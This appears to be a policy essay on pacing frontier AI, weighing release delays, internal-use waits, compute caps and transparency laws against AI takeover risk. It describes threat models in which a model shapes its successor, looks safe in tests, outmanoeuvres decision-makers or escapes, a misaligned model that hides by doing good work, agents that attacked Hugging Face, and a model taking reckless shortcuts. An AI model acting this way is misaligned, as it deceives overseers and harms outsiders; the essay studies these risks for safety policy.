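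The attack did little to slow the spread of AI into other institutions. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, but began to release it eight days after the technical report. OpenAI released its dots at the end of September, and many companies had them within weeks. Those companies may have judged that a finished product with its safeguards on is much safer than a research model in a hacking test, and OpenAI's experiments give some support for that view. The attack changed how one laboratory tests its models, and perhaps how several laboratories report their failures, but AI's access to institutions kept growing, and a later system that can plan dangerously could inherit that access.

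## Whether holding back deployment makes the danger smaller

Institutions kept connecting AI agents to their systems after the July attack. Anyone who thinks this is happening too fast could ask for later model releases, fewer permissions from institutions, or slower development. These measures have different effects on whether AI gains broad access before or after it can plan dangerously.

Delaying a release keeps a new model out of banks and ministries, which limits its breadth of access and widens the release gap. Limiting permissions reduces the depth of access. For example, a company might buy the newest model but keep it out of the approval queue, or end its access whenever the provider changes the model. Slowing development, or restricting what a developer may do with a new model internally, postpones dangerous planning.

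Only limits on permissions reduce the access that a later model can inherit. If a release is delayed, institutions keep giving the older model accounts, and the new model takes them over on the day it comes out. Slower development also gives institutions more time to connect their systems to AI before a model can plan dangerously.

The illustrative curves from the earlier calculation roughly show the size of this effect. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months and the odds of access doubling every 9 months, a public model became dangerous in month 19, with access to 32% of important institutions. If laboratories have no lead today but start holding back every new model for six months, a public model becomes dangerous in about month 24, with access to 41%. By then the developer's unreleased model has a horizon of about 3,900 hours, more than three times that of the public model.

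That unreleased model can be dangerous too. If knowing its developer well is as useful to it as access to a tenth of important institutions, it becomes dangerous in month 25. On these numbers, holding models back for more than about eight months gains no further time, because the first model that can plan dangerously is then one that has not been released.

### How a delay can backfire

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note the AI Futures Project posted around June 2026, argues against delaying release without other measures. By then, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for four months without a general release, and the US government had just restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

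The note describes a takeover as the end of a loop. A developer uses a model internally to automate its research, and that model builds a more capable one, which the developer releases. If the new model wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise it starts building its own successor, and the loop repeats. The note predicts that the takeover will follow a public release, because a publicly deployed system needs less capability to succeed than one confined to its developer. The knowledge gap could be part of the reason, since a released system has accounts at many institutions and can read the files those accounts give it access to.

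This seems to favour holding models back, but a released model gets its goals from the process that built it, and an earlier model may already have been running that process, as Agent-4 does in the AI 2027 scenario. A developer that planned to stop a successor like Agent-5 at the point of release would face a system that can look safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape, while rivals pressed ahead. The author thinks such a plan is very unlikely to work. One reader replied that models in internal use are probably the much greater takeover risk, which is another reason to intervene early.

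Delaying public release also makes it harder for officials and voters to understand the technology, because they can't use it. It leaves a few people in control of the best models, and outside safety researchers have to study weaker ones. The author thinks a release to selected partners, like Mythos Preview's, avoids few of these problems, and therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

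For models that can nearly automate AI research, the author would go further and have companies release them publicly *before* using them in their own research. Customers would then use a model before it had a chance to shape a successor, and its mistakes may matter less in their work than in AI research. But thousands of institutions would also be using the model before its developer had much experience with it. The note weighs several drawbacks of public release but does not consider what the models would learn about those institutions.

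### Misuse and faster research

The more familiar reason to delay a release is that someone might use the model to build a biological weapon or attack a network. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces this risk in the short term. The effect over roughly one to five years is less clear, because defenders also lose time with the model and would be less prepared for a sudden jump in public capability. Biology may be a better case for restriction than hacking. Attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting many defenders.

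The author thinks faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model. Competitors can use the model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers (distillation). Both bring dangerous planning closer and shrink the leading company's lead, leaving it less room to slow down. Anthropic has started trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which would reduce this harm. The author still guesses that the benefits of release are larger, but is far from confident.

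Customers also use computing power that could go to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Moving some from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capabilities research delays them. In the baseline, moving it from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested also cuts capabilities research, but it lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

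So serving customers less could help a good deal, but only if the laboratory uses the savings for safety, which a release delay doesn't guarantee. Gan's model also treats what customers get simply as a service with a value, so it leaves out what the public learns from using AI and what AI learns from its users.

### Who learns faster

Wide deployment gives both people and AI a chance to learn about each other. If people learn faster, early release could make a later takeover attempt harder, even though the AI planning it would also know more.

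A connected agent can read a year of mail in an afternoon, even if it misunderstands some of it. Institutions take much longer to respond to new technology. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and develop responses, and that this may not speed up when AI does.

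The response to the July attack fits this pattern, because it was quick where one company controlled the remedy and slow where many people had to agree. However, Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress can push policymakers to act.

AI probably learns faster than society does at any single institution, but society's lessons spread more easily. Thousands of companies can change their practices after one published account of a break-in, whereas copies of a model at those companies can't combine what they have read unless something connects them.

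Wide use can also give people false confidence. It exposes clumsy systems well, but a misaligned model that is waiting for a better chance is harder to detect because it does good work in the meantime.

Not every lesson requires a public release, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model, and Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's reckless shortcuts in internal use. The public can learn about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models if developers disclose it, though people learn less about what a model can do from disclosure than from using it.

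A wide release with narrow permissions would let people learn much of what they would learn from one with broad permissions, while teaching AI less about institutions. Someone who uses a new model for recipes and homework learns a lot about its abilities and reveals almost nothing about how a bank works, whereas a financial controller who connects the model to an approval queue reveals a great deal.

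Restricting an agent's access would make it less useful to companies, since much of its value comes from that access. Faults that appear only in long working sessions would also stay hidden for longer. But a company can limit permissions without waiting for a law or a treaty. If the agent's access keys expired at each model change, the company's security staff would have to decide again how much access to give the stronger model.

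### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several measures at Anthropic on 30 November and proposed stricter ones for the whole industry. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

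The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The effect can be this small because researchers go on improving their methods, which the January run can then use. They can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this stage has no effect on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has proposed basing common limits on that measure.

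*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be correct even if Lifland is right, because the delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages anyway. Another considered the staff moves a real sacrifice. An estimate in days also leaves out the benefit of better security, since a thief who stole the weights could ignore every limit Anthropic sets for itself.

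Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Together, these two measures could produce what the AI Futures note warns against. From the fifteenth day until the release pause ends, Anthropic's researchers can use a model to build its successor while ordinary customers have no access to the model. Westover (2026) similarly argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that rules blocking only dangerous deployments discourage companies from releasing models, which can leave people less aware of what AI can do and give them a false sense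 of security. The pause does keep the newest planner out of most institutions. Neither the harm nor the benefit will be large if the pause lasts only a few weeks.

The 14-day wait covers capabilities research but not Anthropic's other work. A new model could still help with security or product code on its first day, and learn about the company in the process. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a stricter version. A developer would file a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. This would also delay the model's access to the developer's ordinary systems.

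### What a longer wait would gain

Amodei's proposal for legislation includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such a wait using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

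*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the same project, would limit computing power instead. Companies could use no more than 15% of theirs for capabilities research from January 2027.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
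| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

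All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from its model, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about a 14-day wait. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but the modelled delay is less than half of that because work continues during each wait. With 60-day waits, the delay would be about a third of a year.

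A limit on computing power may slow research more than a wait does. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in the computing power available for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

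In an example from Larsen and Dean, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. If labour and total computing power stay the same, the formula gives a 42% slower rate of progress. Delaying deployment leaves the computing power in place and removes only the newest model's labour.

In the same example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a higher minimum of about 70% for customers, with 25% for safety research that companies would have to publish. Such rules would slow the growth of planning ability and make AI more plentiful for everyone outside the companies, so broad access would be more likely to come first. That would be good for public understanding, but institutions would need to be stricter about permissions just as AI became cheaper and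 easier to connect.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also propose that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its goals to a successor. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate limits on computing power for AI research as about as good as such lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

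As described at the start, longer delays also give a dangerous planner access to more institutions. On the illustrative curves, four more months would raise its access from 32% of important institutions to about 39%, unless institutions used the time to tighten permissions.

### Legal duties inside the laboratory

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover both the release and the internal use of frontier models. Before releasing one, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a transparency report on its assessment of catastrophic risks, its evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 already applies, and the RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

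According to Maheshwari and colleagues, both laws require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for much the same. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument for why that is safe. These duties to plan and report don't make a developer wait 14 days, or any other fixed period, before its staff use a model. Amodei's proposal would go further and let the government block internal training and use as well as releases.

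*Beware delaying public deployment* lists the transparency reports among the rules that could widen the release gap. The reports probably add little to the gap, because a developer can write one while it tests the model, and Anthropic already publishes long reports like these. The note raises a similar worry about making developers liable for substantial harm. They might delay releases to avoid lawsuits but keep using the same models internally, where the models don't directly harm outsiders. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that internal models can directly harm outsiders. If California wins its lawsuit over the attack, developers will have a financial reason to be careful with models that no customer has used.
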